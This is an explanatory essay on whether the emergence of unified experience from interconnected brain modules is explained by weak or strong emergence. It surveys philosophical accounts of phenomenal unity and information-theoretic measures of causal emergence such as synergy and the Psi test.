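# Unified experience from interconnected modules, and whether "emergence" explains it

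## What the claim says and the terms it needs

The human brain has many specialised subsystems. Some regions respond mainly to colour and shape, others to sound or touch, and separate networks serve attention, language and the control of action. Yet a waking person seems to have one experience at a time. Someone reading in a garden sees the page, hears birds and feels an ache in the shoulder, all as parts of a single scene. Many neuroscientists, philosophers and science writers attribute this unity to emergence, by which they mean that densely interacting subsystems give rise to a unified experience that none of them could produce alone.

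Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, develop this claim in detail. They looked for neural features that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods share but simpler animals lack. Their list includes a brain with many computing modules that are "separate but highly interconnected", and higher levels of processing that make unified consciousness possible. On this account, consciousness is a process of the whole system and is absent from any individual neuron. Feinberg and Mallatt chose the three animal groups partly because they assumed that an animal whose sensory maps converge in the brain has a unified image of its surroundings. Their list therefore describes what such brains have in common, and is not a test of whether convergence produces unity.

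Other versions are looser. *A Modular Theory of Subjective Consciousness for Natural and Artificial Minds* (2025) treats consciousness as a matter of degree that depends on the progressive integration of specialised modules. An essay in Aeon draws an analogy with markets, where the traders' interaction produces the right price even though no single trader's decision contains it. The analogy fits results that no single part contains, but it is disputed whether experience is such a result.

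The claim contains five assertions:

1. The whole, a brain or some other system of connected modules, has experience.
2. That experience is unified.
3. No part of the system has the experience or could produce it.
4. The interconnection of the parts brings it about.
5. Calling this "emergence" explains it.

Evidence for one of these assertions may not support the next. A study might find that brain regions interact more when people report seeing something, which bears on the fourth assertion but not the fifth. The fifth also depends on what "emergence" means. Feinberg and Mallatt mean weak emergence, in which a property follows in principle from the parts and their interactions. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a passage quoted in *Consciousness, brain, neuroplasticity*, calls consciousness the one clear case of strong emergence, in which the property does not follow from them even in principle.

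### Experience and its unity

Philosophers have no agreed definition that breaks experience, or phenomenal consciousness, into simpler components. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, defines it by example instead. He asks the reader to pinch the back of a hand, hum a tune silently or recall being thirsty. There is something it is like to be in each of these states, but not to undergo the early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from the light on the retina, or to have known five minutes ago, without thinking about it, that pomegranates are red. Schwitzgebel lists unity among ten features that experience might necessarily have, and he argues that neither introspection nor conceptual analysis can tell us which of them are necessary. Showing that a system has experience would therefore not settle whether its experience is unified.

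In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, the philosophers Bayne and Chalmers (2003) explain unity using cases like the reader in the garden. There is something it is like to see the book, and something it is like to feel the ache. The two experiences are phenomenally unified if there is also something it is like to have them together, and if this joint experience includes what it is like to have each one. Bayne and Chalmers say that the joint experience "subsumes" the other two. If all of a person's experiences at a moment are unified, the person has one total experience that subsumes the rest.

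Bayne and Chalmers argue that a conjunction of experiences need not itself be an experience, so phenomenal unity doesn't follow trivially from the fact that someone has both experience A and experience B. For example, if one person sees the book and another has the ache, both experiences exist, but nobody has the pair. Phenomenal unity is also broader than some other relations called unity. The redness and rectangular shape of the book belong to one object, while the birdsong and the ache do not, and a mood of melancholy may have no location in the space where the reader sees the book and hears the birds. All of these can still be parts of one experience. The definition also doesn't require a single area of the brain to host them.

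For Bayne and Chalmers, smaller experiences are unified because they are parts of a larger one. Barry Dainton reverses this order of explanation. In *Phenomenal Unity*, Dainton (2008) begins with the smaller experiences and a relation between them, co-consciousness, which he takes to be basic and unanalysable. He rejects the proposals that experiences become unified by lying in a single phenomenal space or by falling under a single act of awareness. *Co-consciousness*, a review of Dainton's earlier book *Stream of Consciousness*, illustrates the relation with someone who has a pain in one foot while listening to music. The two experiences are typically co-conscious, and together they make up one experience of feeling the pain while hearing the music. Bayne and Chalmers would describe the case in nearly the same words, but they disagree with Dainton about whether the relation or the whole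 experience comes first.

Both accounts assume that a unified experience has smaller experiences as parts. Some philosophers deny this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) explains. They think the book, the birds and the ache are all part of the content of one experience, which contains no smaller experiences. If they are right, modules don't each add a small experience to a larger one, although each might still add content. All of these positions are about what unity consists in, and they leave open what brings it about, including any role the brain plays.

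Functional unity is a different property, which Bayne and Chalmers call access unity. Suppose a reader has one mental state with the content P, that there is a book, and another with the content Q, that the reader's shoulder hurts. The states are functionally unified if the conjunction P-and-Q is available for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of action. The reader could then say both things at once, or put the book down to rest the shoulder. The reader doesn't have to do either, because functional unity requires only that the information be available.

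Functional unity can fail in healthy people. In an experiment George Sperling published in 1960, viewers saw a grid of three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds. When a tone after the flash indicated which row to report, viewers correctly named an average of 3.3 of its four letters, whichever row it was. When they had to report the whole grid, they averaged 4.5 of the twelve letters. Bayne and Chalmers take this to mean that each row was available just after the flash but that the rows were not available together, because the route to report had limited capacity. They see no reason to think that the experience itself was disunified. There was presumably something it was like to see the whole grid, whether the viewers experienced twelve sharp letters or twelve hazy patches.

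They concede that the data could also mean viewers had access to everything at first and reporting destroyed that access. But a system with such a bottleneck is at least possible, which is enough for their argument that functional disunity does not entail phenomenal disunity. Nearly all the evidence on the subject comes from behavioural tests, which measure functional unity, so a conclusion about phenomenal unity needs a further premise.

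### Subjects and modules

Counting the subjects in a brain requires a definition of "subject" that doesn't assume one per body. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole*, define a subject as a maximal bundle of unified experiences. If experiences A, B and C are each unified with the other two, one subject has all three. If a fourth experience, D, is unified with none of them, a second subject has D, even if all four occur in one body. A subject in this sense need not be a person or a self.

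Under this definition, the experiences of one subject are unified by definition, so to be informative, the second assertion must mean that the experiences in a brain form one bundle and not several. Bundles might conceivably overlap, with experience A unified with B, and B with C, but A not with C. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that such partial unity is impossible.

A module is a subsystem that does a specialised job and interacts more within itself than with the rest of the system. In a Vanderbilt University report on a study of awareness, the neuroscientist René Marois says that the nodes in each of the brain's networks for attention, language and control connect densely with one another and not with the nodes of other networks. A subsystem can fit this definition whether or not it has any experience of its own.

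Two readings of the third assertion differ on that question. The modest reading is that no module has the whole experience of book, birds and ache. This is nearly a truism if the visual module supplies only the book and the auditory module only the birds. The stronger reading is that no module could have any experience without the others. Feinberg and Mallatt observe that an individual neuron is not conscious, but this does not establish the stronger reading, because a module is a large network of neurons.

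The biologist Lacalli (2025), in *Scaling up from sentience*, describes the two corresponding pictures of the brain. On what he describes as the majority view, experience arises from large-scale patterns of activity in the cerebral cortex, often together with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. On the alternative, which he develops, the total experience is the sum of contributions from small modules, each of which can generate an experience by itself. He uses "module" in a special sense, to mean a group of neurons that acts as a source of conscious sensation. If this alternative is correct, the modest reading is true and the stronger one is false.

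Lacalli's main evidence, which he takes up again in *The function(s) of consciousness revisited*, comes from small "hotspots" below the cortex that other researchers link to feelings of pleasure. He grants that nobody has determined whether other sensations have hotspots, and that his model does not explain how a local signal comes to seem global. A hotspot that contributes to pleasure in an intact brain might produce nothing in isolation. Though limited, this evidence is enough to show that the stronger reading is a substantive hypothesis that does not follow from the modest one.

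### Kinds of connection and their arrangement

"Connected" is ambiguous too. Sporns (2007), in *Brain connectivity*, separates three meanings. Structural connectivity is the pattern of physical links, such as nerve fibres and synapses (the junctions between neurons). Functional connectivity is statistical dependence, as when the activity of two regions rises and falls together. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one region on another.

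Marois and his colleagues found that the whole brain appeared to become more functionally connected when people reported being aware of a target. "Functionally connected" means that activity in different regions was correlated. The nerve fibres linking those regions do not regrow between trials, and correlation alone does not show which region influenced which.

The number of links is also distinct from their arrangement. Four modules, for sight, hearing, touch and memory, can have twelve one-way links between them. Each wiring below uses exactly four of those links.

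| Wiring | Links | Which modules can affect which |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | sight → hearing → touch → memory → sight | Every module affects every other, directly or through its neighbours, and effects can return to their source |
| Two pairs | sight ⇄ hearing; touch ⇄ memory | Each module affects only its partner |
| One-way | sight → touch; sight → memory; hearing → touch; hearing → memory | Sight and hearing affect touch and memory, and nothing returns |

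All three have the same density, a third of the possible links, but only the ring allows every module to influence every other. The one-way wiring also shows how the three kinds of connectivity can differ. Touch and memory have no link and do not affect each other, yet their activity will tend to correlate because both receive signals from the same two sources. An observer who measured only the correlation could wrongly conclude that they are connected.

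The size and apparent complexity of a brain structure can be poor guides to whether it gives rise to consciousness. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, ask why the cerebral cortex gives rise to consciousness while the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, does not, though it has more neurons and appears just as complicated. Feinberg and Mallatt point to the cerebellum's lack of extensive cross-communication, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) points to its highly modular anatomy. Both answers concern how the parts are arranged, and the two main theories of how connection unifies experience specify different arrangements. One specifies a shared channel that broadcasts information to many modules. The other specifies a web of causal influence that loses something wherever it is cut.

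### The hard problem

Suppose neuroscientists could fully explain the brain's wiring, how the brain brings separate pieces of information together, and how a person comes to report them. One could still ask why any of this should come with experience. Chalmers named this the hard problem. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, he asks, "Why should physical processing give rise to a rich inner life at all?" In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, he takes it as beyond question that experience is closely associated with physical processes in systems such as brains, but he thinks the reason for the association is still missing. Bayne and Chalmers find the same gap in explanations of unity. They distinguish the engineering problem of how the brain combines colour and shape, so that a person can report a red square, from the problem of why the person experiences a red square, and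 they argue that solving the first could leave the second unsolved. Feinberg and Mallatt disagree about experience in general. They hold that ordinary emergence in living, complex brains leaves no scientific gap, only a difference between having an experience and observing a brain from outside.

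## Weak and strong emergence

The philosophers who first used "emergence" as a technical term wanted a position between dualism, the view that the mind is a separate substance, and reductionism, the view that a living or thinking thing is nothing more than its physical parts. They held that some properties depend entirely on how a thing's parts are arranged but are still new. Weak and strong emergence are two accounts of what "new" means.

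### From Mill to Broad

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways that causes combine. In the first, the joint effect of several causes is the sum of their separate effects. When two people push a stalled car from behind, for example, the total force on it is the sum of their pushes. Mill called the laws of such effects homopathic, and the laws of effects that are not sums heteropathic. Hydrogen and oxygen, for example, combine to form water, which resembles neither gas, and Mill thought that the behaviour of living bodies is also not the sum of the behaviour of their elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains that, on his view, heteropathic laws supplement the basic laws of physics without replacing them. In 1875 George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergent" for Mill's heteropathic effects.

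If an effect counts as emergent whenever it differs from the sum of its causes' separate effects, then emergent effects are everywhere. Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, mention Alexander Bain's observation that a triple dose of medicine does not make a patient recover three times as fast.

C. D. Broad set a stricter test in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). A characteristic property of a whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation and in wholes with other arrangements. Someone trying to predict the properties of ammonia, for example, may use everything there is to know about nitrogen and hydrogen on their own and in other compounds. Broad still thought that the parts and their arrangement completely determine an emergent property, so any whole with the same parts in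 the same arrangement has it.

The link between arrangement and property is then a law of its own. Broad called it a trans-ordinal law because it connects two levels of nature, and he described such laws as "unique and ultimate". He gave the path of colliding billiard balls as an example of a property that is not emergent, since one can work it out from the laws of motion and the starting conditions. His examples of emergence came mostly from chemistry. He said, for instance, that nobody could know what ammonia smells like before smelling it. Early critics objected that people learned the laws of motion from observation too, so Broad had not shown that chemical laws are of a different kind.

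Chemistry soon became a poor source of examples. Broad had said that if chemistry were mechanistic, one could deduce an element's chemical behaviour from the number and arrangement of its particles, without observing a sample. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond, and physicists and chemists went on to explain bonding in many other molecules. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin concluded in 1992 that these advances caused the decline of British Emergentism, the movement that ran from Mill to Broad. Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute this history, arguing that philosophical criticism caused the decline and that early quantum mechanics seemed favourable to emergence. They do not contest McLaughlin's separate claim that the doctrine is false.

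Two problems remain from Broad's chemical examples. The first is a technical one about molecular structure, which Scerri notes, in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, does not strictly follow from quantum mechanics. For instance, ethanol and dimethyl ether contain the same nine atoms in different arrangements, yet they have the same full Hamiltonian, the quantum-mechanical expression for the energy of their particles. Robin Hendry takes structure to be strongly emergent, while critics reply that the difficulty comes from idealisations in how scientists apply the theory. The second problem concerns the smell of ammonia. Quantum chemistry can explain the molecule's structure and its reactions, including those in the nose, but this leaves open whether one could deduce what ammonia smells like to someone.

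### Weak emergence and the Game of Life

Interest in emergence revived from the 1970s, largely because scientists began to study complex systems in which simple parts produce intricate behaviour. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, proposed a definition to suit this work. It applies to systems with many small parts and a rule for how each part changes from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and external conditions, such as the starting arrangement, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule to every part, moment by moment.

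Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It uses an unlimited grid of square cells, each either living or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are living, and a living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are living. All other cells are dead at the next step. The table shows a glider, a pattern of five living cells, over successive steps. Living cells are black, and all cells outside the table are dead.

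| Row | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □■□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ |
| 2 | □□■□ | ■□■□ | □□■□ | □■□□ | □□■□ |
| 3 | ■■■□ | □■■□ | ■□■□ | □□■■ | □□□■ |
| 4 | □□□□ | □■□□ | □■■□ | □■■□ | □■■■ |

In the first step, the living cell in row 1 and the leftmost cell in row 3 die because each has only one living neighbour. The other three living cells have two or three living neighbours and survive. Two dead cells, the first cell in row 2 and the second cell in row 4, come alive because each has exactly three living neighbours. In the second step, the second cell in row 3 dies because it has four living neighbours. By step 4 the original shape has returned, one cell to the right and one cell down.

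The glider's travel across the grid consists only of cells switching on and off. No cell moves, and the rule has no terms for shapes or movement.

A lone glider does not quite meet Bedau's definition, however, because someone who has worked through four steps can calculate that it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal after 400 steps, without simulating the rest. A better example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five living cells, which expands irregularly and throws off gliders. The only known way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it. Bedau's later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, reports that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

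Bedau argues that even a calculator that was far faster than any human and never made a mistake would have to go through the steps to predict a weakly emergent state. The difficulty therefore does not come only from human limits. If someone discovered a shortcut for predicting the R pentomino's fate, we would learn that its fate had never been weakly emergent.

*Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) uses a looser definition, on which a phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. A glider easily meets this definition. The two definitions agree on the point that matters most for experience, which is that everything in a case like the Game of Life follows from the cells, the rule and the starting arrangement.

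Bedau also describes a much broader usage, in which a property is nominally emergent if the whole has it and it is a kind of property that the parts cannot have. A circle has a shape, for example, but its points do not. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) reviews examples from across the sciences and takes novelty in roughly this sense as the defining feature of emergence. McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability or irreducibility is necessary or sufficient for it. The drawback is that this usage covers almost everything. Chalmers remarks that filing cabinets and decks of cards would have plenty of emergent properties.

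### Strong emergence and consciousness

In *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when it arises from a lower-level domain but truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths in that domain. He considers consciousness the one clear case, and *Varieties of Emergence*, an earlier version of the essay, briefly gives two reasons. First, a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Second, it seems coherent to suppose a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious, or in which people have different experiences. Such a world would be contradictory if the physical facts logically settled the facts about experience.

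Chalmers still finds it plausible that duplicating a person's brain state in our world would also duplicate their experience. But he thinks this would follow from laws of nature rather than from logic. He therefore holds that nature contains basic psychophysical laws, which link physical states to experiences in ways that physical laws don't explain. He compares them to Broad's trans-ordinal laws.

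Chalmers sees consciousness as the one clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a being with unlimited powers of reasoning, given all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness, could deduce everything else, including the facts of chemistry, biology and economics. He allows that the laws of chemistry may not follow from the laws of physics, but anyone who knew the position of every atom throughout space and time could plausibly work out which molecules there are. He thinks even the complete physical facts would not be enough to deduce the facts about experience.

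A strongly emergent property in this sense need not have any effects. Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. If experience is only an emergent quality, it accompanies brain activity without affecting it. Emergent behaviour would mean that the low-level laws are incomplete, because certain large-scale arrangements would have consequences that those laws alone would not produce. This is called downward causation. Chalmers considers it coherent but knows of no compelling evidence for it, and suggests certain interpretations of quantum mechanics as the most likely place to find it.

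### Whether experience could be weakly emergent

Neuroscientists who call experience emergent usually mean something like Bedau's sense or Chalmers's weak one. An argument that Chalmers gives in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* threatens this position. Applied to weak emergence, it has three premises:

1. A weakly emergent property follows in principle from a physical account of the parts and their interactions.
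2. A physical account describes structure, which is how things are arranged and related, and function, which is what they do. Only further facts about structure and function follow from such an account.
3. What an experience is like is not a fact about structure or function.

If all three premises are true, experience is not weakly emergent. The Game of Life illustrates the second. Conway proved that gliders and other patterns can serve as the signals and switches of a computer able to run any algorithm. Elaborate functions are therefore derivable from the rule, but each is still a pattern of cells or something a pattern does.

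Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, restate the argument in a paper on whether machines could be conscious. They imagine a neuroscience advanced enough to predict, from a complete measurement of someone's brain, that the person will soon praise the redness of a rose. This would explain the utterance, but they argue that it would not address the hard problem. They contrast experience with life and the wetness of water, which they regard as collective behaviour that an outside observer could describe in full. They also reject strong emergence, calling it "a miracle", and conclude that experience is fundamental and that matter is how it appears from outside.

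To support the argument, they say that a perfect account of brain function would contain no feeling, just as a perfect computer simulation of a rainstorm is not wet. This analogy does not support the third premise, because a property can be derivable from a simulation that lacks it. A good enough simulation of water molecules would let someone work out that real water is wet, which is why Bekkers and Ciaunica count wetness as weakly emergent. The argument has to rest on the claim that experience, unlike wetness, is more than structure and function.

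Physicalists, who hold that everything is ultimately physical, have three main replies.

One view is that the gap between brain activity and experience is in our concepts, not in the world. People can think about a pain by having it, or think about the same state as a pattern of neural firing. The two concepts work so differently that no reasoning leads from one to the other, yet both may pick out a single state. On this view, the colour-blind scientist who sees red for the first time gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Bekkers and Ciaunica discuss a related position, the identity theory of the 1950s, which holds that a feeling is a brain process just as lightning is an electrical discharge. Opponents of the theory reply that someone who knew enough about charge, air and light could work out that the discharge would produce the flash and the thunder, but nobody has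 shown how to work out from a brain process that it would produce pain.

The reply also shows a problem with defining strong emergence by what can be deduced. If pain is a brain process but no one could deduce this from physics, pain meets the 2006 definition even though there are no extra laws. Chalmers's further conclusion that nature needs psychophysical laws depends on rejecting this possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry avoids the problem by classifying accounts of emergence by whether they are compatible with physicalism. By that standard, a pain identical to a brain process is not strongly emergent.

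Functionalists reject the third premise. They say that pain is a state that injury typically causes and that leads to crying out, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. If so, explaining what plays this role explains the pain. They can point out that life once seemed just as hard to explain. In 1920, Samuel Alexander held that life was a new quality that "admits no explanation", and biologists have since explained much of it. The comparison has limits, because explaining life mostly meant explaining what organisms do, such as growing, reproducing and repairing themselves. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether experience is also a matter of what something does.

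Illusionists agree that no functional account would yield experience as Chalmers describes it, but they deny that such experience exists. On their view, science has to explain why brains lead people to believe that they have experiences with qualities beyond structure and function. Bekkers and Ciaunica object that this means giving up the most certain thing anyone knows. Illusionists can answer that the feeling of certainty is also a product of the brain and may be mistaken. If illusionists are right, there is no hard problem for emergence to solve, though the brain's integration of information still needs an explanation.

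None of these replies derives experience from facts about neurons, but they give reasons to think that the lack of such a derivation does not show that experience is something beyond the physical.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if emergent properties are distinct from their physical bases, they have no causal work left to do. Suppose that someone touches a hot stove, feels pain and pulls the hand away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument with five premises, which apply to this case as follows:

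- Dependence: the pain occurs only if some suitable brain state occurs, and that brain state guarantees the pain.
- Reality: the pain exists.
- Efficacy: the pain has effects, such as the movement of the hand.
- Distinctness: the pain is not the same thing as the brain state.
- Closure: every physical effect has a purely physical cause that is sufficient for it.

Closure implies that the movement has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state, and Efficacy implies that the pain causes the movement too. Since the pain and the brain state are both real and distinct, the movement has two sufficient causes, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment. That can happen by coincidence, but Kim found it implausible that it would happen every time anyone acted on a feeling.

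The pain is also superfluous if it causes only other mental states, such as fear. The fear depends on a brain state of its own. The brain state underlying the pain causes the brain state underlying the fear, which guarantees the fear.

Strong emergentists who believe in downward causation reject Closure. They say that the pain contributes something the physical causes do not, so the causes do not compete. One objection, made on the physicist's blog Backreaction (2020), is that strong emergence would require objects whose behaviour conflicts with the standard model of particle physics. McLaughlin's view is more moderate. The basic equations of physics take forces or energies as inputs, and he sees no inconsistency in adding a force that appears only in certain complex arrangements, but he says there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for one.

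Epiphenomenalists reject Efficacy instead. They think the brain state causes both the pain and the movement, and the pain causes nothing. This view is compatible with Closure and the standard model, so the objection on Backreaction does not apply to it. But it has the awkward consequence that an experience plays no part in producing someone's belief that they are having it, or their statement that it hurts.

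Kim preferred to reject Distinctness for beliefs, desires and other states that can be defined by their causal role. He did not think this worked for the felt quality of experience. For example, two people might be functionally alike even though one experiences colours as the reverse of how the other does. Bekkers and Ciaunica cite his later conclusion that such qualities are a "mental residue" without causal power. The exclusion argument therefore left Kim with an exception to physicalism for felt experience, which is also where Chalmers sees strong emergence.

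Weak emergentists can accept all five premises and deny that the result is objectionable. For example, someone's thirst may be real and distinct from the underlying brain state, because a slightly different brain state would have produced the same thirst and the same reach for a glass. But on this account, the causal powers of the thirst are a subset of those of the brain state. Only one power produces the reach, so separate causes do not coincide. Strong emergentists who claim that experience has new powers cannot give this reply.

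### Strawson's objection to brute emergence

Galen Strawson's 2006 objection concerns the origin of experience, not its effects. He accepts that liquid water emerges from molecules that are not liquid, because we can see how large numbers of molecules sliding past one another make up something that flows. He argues that there is no comparable way to understand how wholly non-experiential ingredients could give rise to experience. To say that it just happens at a certain level of complexity is to posit brute emergence, which Strawson considers unintelligible. He concludes that the basic constituents of the physical world must involve experience, a view known as panpsychism.

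Defenders of strong emergence reply that every explanation ends in something unexplained. Physicists can explain why masses attract or why charges have the effects they do only by appeal to brute laws, which have no further explanation. Alexander thought that investigators should accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", and Chalmers gives his psychophysical laws the same status as other basic laws. On this view, a brute law linking brain states to experience is no less intelligible than a brute law of physics.

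The comparison shows that bruteness alone is no objection, but the two kinds of law differ in scope. The familiar basic laws apply to particles everywhere, alone or in combination. An emergentist's psychophysical law would not apply to anything for most of the history of the universe, and would then take effect when matter formed certain complicated arrangements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that this adds something inexplicable at an arbitrary point. It also gives the reply that something can be fundamental, in the sense that other things do not constitute it, without being a building block found everywhere. This reply answers the charge of incoherence but not the charge of arbitrariness. Panpsychists avoid the charge of arbitrariness by placing experience at the most basic level of reality, but they then have to explain how small experiences combine into a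 person's experience, which is known as the combination problem.

### What each sense commits a speaker to

Calling unified experience nominally emergent means only that a whole brain has it and its parts cannot have it. This restates the claim that no part has the experience, and it is compatible with almost any theory of consciousness. It doesn't even imply that the connections between modules matter.

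If unified experience is weakly emergent, it follows in principle from facts about the modules and their interactions. Feinberg and Mallatt are committed to this claim, so they must reject a premise of the argument from structure and function. The claim is modest for functional unity, because an account of how signals from different modules reach a common system for speech could show why a reader can report both the page and the ache. For phenomenal unity, someone who makes this claim must also hold that what it is like to have the two experiences together follows from such an account. Bedau's definition also requires that no derivation shorter than a simulation exists, which few people who call experience emergent have argued.

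Someone who means strong emergence, as Chalmers does, denies that experience can be derived from what the parts do and accepts basic laws connecting physical states with experiences. They must then say whether experience affects the brain. If it does, the physical laws as we know them are incomplete, and experiments could in principle show this. If it does not, they must explain why people's reports about their experience are accurate. Interconnected modules would produce unified experience only given the extra laws, and studies of the brain could at best discover which patterns of connection those laws involve. They also could not cite market prices or gliders as precedents, since both follow from what the parts do.

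## Measuring what a whole has beyond its parts

No experiment can directly measure whether a property follows in principle from the parts of a system. In the 2010s, researchers began to define emergence as a quantity they could calculate from data or a model. One approach compares how well the whole and its separate parts predict the system's future. Another compares a detailed description of the system with a coarser one. Researchers call a positive result from either approach "causal emergence", although the two can give different results for the same system.

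### Synergy

Both approaches use mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit. Learning the result of a fair coin toss removes one bit of uncertainty.

Synergy is information that several parts carry together but none carries alone. The simplest example is exclusive-or, a rule whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

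| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two fair coin tosses set the inputs. Someone who learns only that the first input is 1 still has an even chance of guessing the output, because the output also depends on the second input. Each input alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the output. Someone who knows both inputs knows the output, so the two inputs together carry 1 bit, all of it synergy.

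Most cases are mixed. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, give the example of a person's two eyes. What the person can still see with either eye closed, such as colour, is redundant information. The extra sense of depth that comes from using both eyes is synergistic. Unique information is what one source carries and the other does not. A framework called partial information decomposition divides the total into these kinds. With two sources, three equations hold:

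- Total information = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic
- Information in the first source alone = redundant + unique to the first
- Information in the second source alone = redundant + unique to the second

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual information, which researchers can calculate. But *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) points out that the three equations have four unknowns. Researchers have to add a definition of one unknown, usually redundancy, and they have proposed several incompatible ones. A common choice sets redundancy equal to the information from whichever source provides less.

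The choice of redundancy measure can greatly change the calculated synergy. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If independent coin tosses set the inputs, each input alone carries about 0.31 bits of information about the output, and together they carry 0.81. The minimum rule gives a redundancy of 0.31 bits and a synergy of 0.5. One could argue that redundancy should be zero because independent coin tosses have nothing in common, which would reduce synergy to 0.19. Exclusive-or avoids this dispute because neither input alone carries any information about the output, so they have none to share.

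### Comparing the whole with the sum of its parts

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses this framework to define emergence over time. The definition applies to features of the whole system that depend only on the current state of its parts, such as the centre of a flock of birds. Such a feature is causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. The paper proves that a system has a causally emergent feature if and only if its parts carry synergy about its future.

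Calculating the full decomposition is impractical for large systems, because the number of terms grows faster than exponentially with the number of parts. Rosas and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler test:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)]

V is the feature, X₁ to Xₙ are the parts, and I is the mutual information between the two items in brackets. The first term measures how well the feature predicts its own next value. The rest sums how well each part alone predicts that value. If Ψ is above zero, the feature is causally emergent under any standard definition of redundancy.

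Suppose three lamps are each lit or dark at random. Their parity is even if an even number are lit, and odd otherwise. At each step, the lamps switch to a random pattern with the same parity. For example, if two lamps are lit, the next pattern has either two lit lamps or none, and the four such patterns are equally likely.

The current parity determines the next parity, so the first term is 1 bit. Someone who sees only one lamp cannot tell whether the total is even or odd, so each lamp contributes 0 bits. Ψ is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Even two of the lamps together would give no information about the next parity. If the lamps kept their parity only 90% of the time, Ψ would be about 0.53 bits.

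Lamps that switched independently at random could not keep their parity constant, so a device that followed this rule would need some link or common source to coordinate them. Ψ shows that the pattern has a collective regularity but does not identify what produces it.

Rosas and colleagues distinguish two forms of causal emergence according to what the feature predicts. In causal decoupling, the feature predicts a later feature of the whole, beyond anything found in the individual parts. The three lamps are an extreme case because their parity persists even though the complete current pattern gives no information about whether a particular lamp will be lit next. Rosas and colleagues call such a feature a "statistical ghost".

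In downward causation, the feature predicts the future of a particular part better than any single part does. Suppose the first lamp will be on next if the current parity is odd and off if it is even, while coin tosses set the other two lamps. No single lamp predicts what the first lamp will do, but the parity predicts it perfectly. Ψ is zero because the coin tosses randomise the next parity. A second test, Δ, detects the downward causation by comparing how well the feature and the separate parts predict one particular part. Here Δ is 1 bit.

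Chalmers uses "downward causation" for something much stronger, in which the low-level laws are incomplete. The first lamp breaks no low-level law, since its rule depends only on the lamps' current states. With two lamps instead of three, the rule is exclusive-or. Rosas and colleagues say that their theory concerns prediction and is unrelated to Chalmers's view of strong emergence. It also doesn't match the usual definitions of weak emergence, because a causally emergent feature may be easy to derive.

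They also tested the Game of Life on a 15-by-15 grid. Each run began with two self-sustaining patterns facing each other and lasted 1,000 steps. Ψ was about 0.58 for a feature that recorded which types of pattern were present, regardless of position. Everything in the game follows from its rule and starting arrangement, so a feature can have a positive Ψ and still be derivable from them.

### Redundancy and large systems

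Now suppose that the three lamps are perfectly correlated, so they are always all lit or all dark, and that they never change. The feature is whether they are lit. It predicts its own future state perfectly, which gives 1 bit, but each lamp predicts that state perfectly too. Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2 bits, because the calculation subtracts the same bit three times.

Redundancy can hide real synergy in the same way, so Rosas and colleagues treat a Ψ of zero or below as inconclusive. They found this problem in a standard computer model of flocking, in which simulated birds steer towards the group, avoid their nearest neighbour and match the direction of others nearby. When the birds did not avoid one another, they circled together and Ψ was negative, but it was positive when avoidance was moderate.

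The problem grows with the number of parts. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) presents a series of corrections that add back the information subtracted too often. The first correction is for information that all the parts share. With three identical lamps, it adds back two bits and raises Ψ from −2 to 0, the correct value because there is no synergy. Further corrections are for information that smaller groups share.

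| System of ten animals | Original Ψ | After first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated birds, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Simulated birds, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Schools of ayu, a Japanese fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

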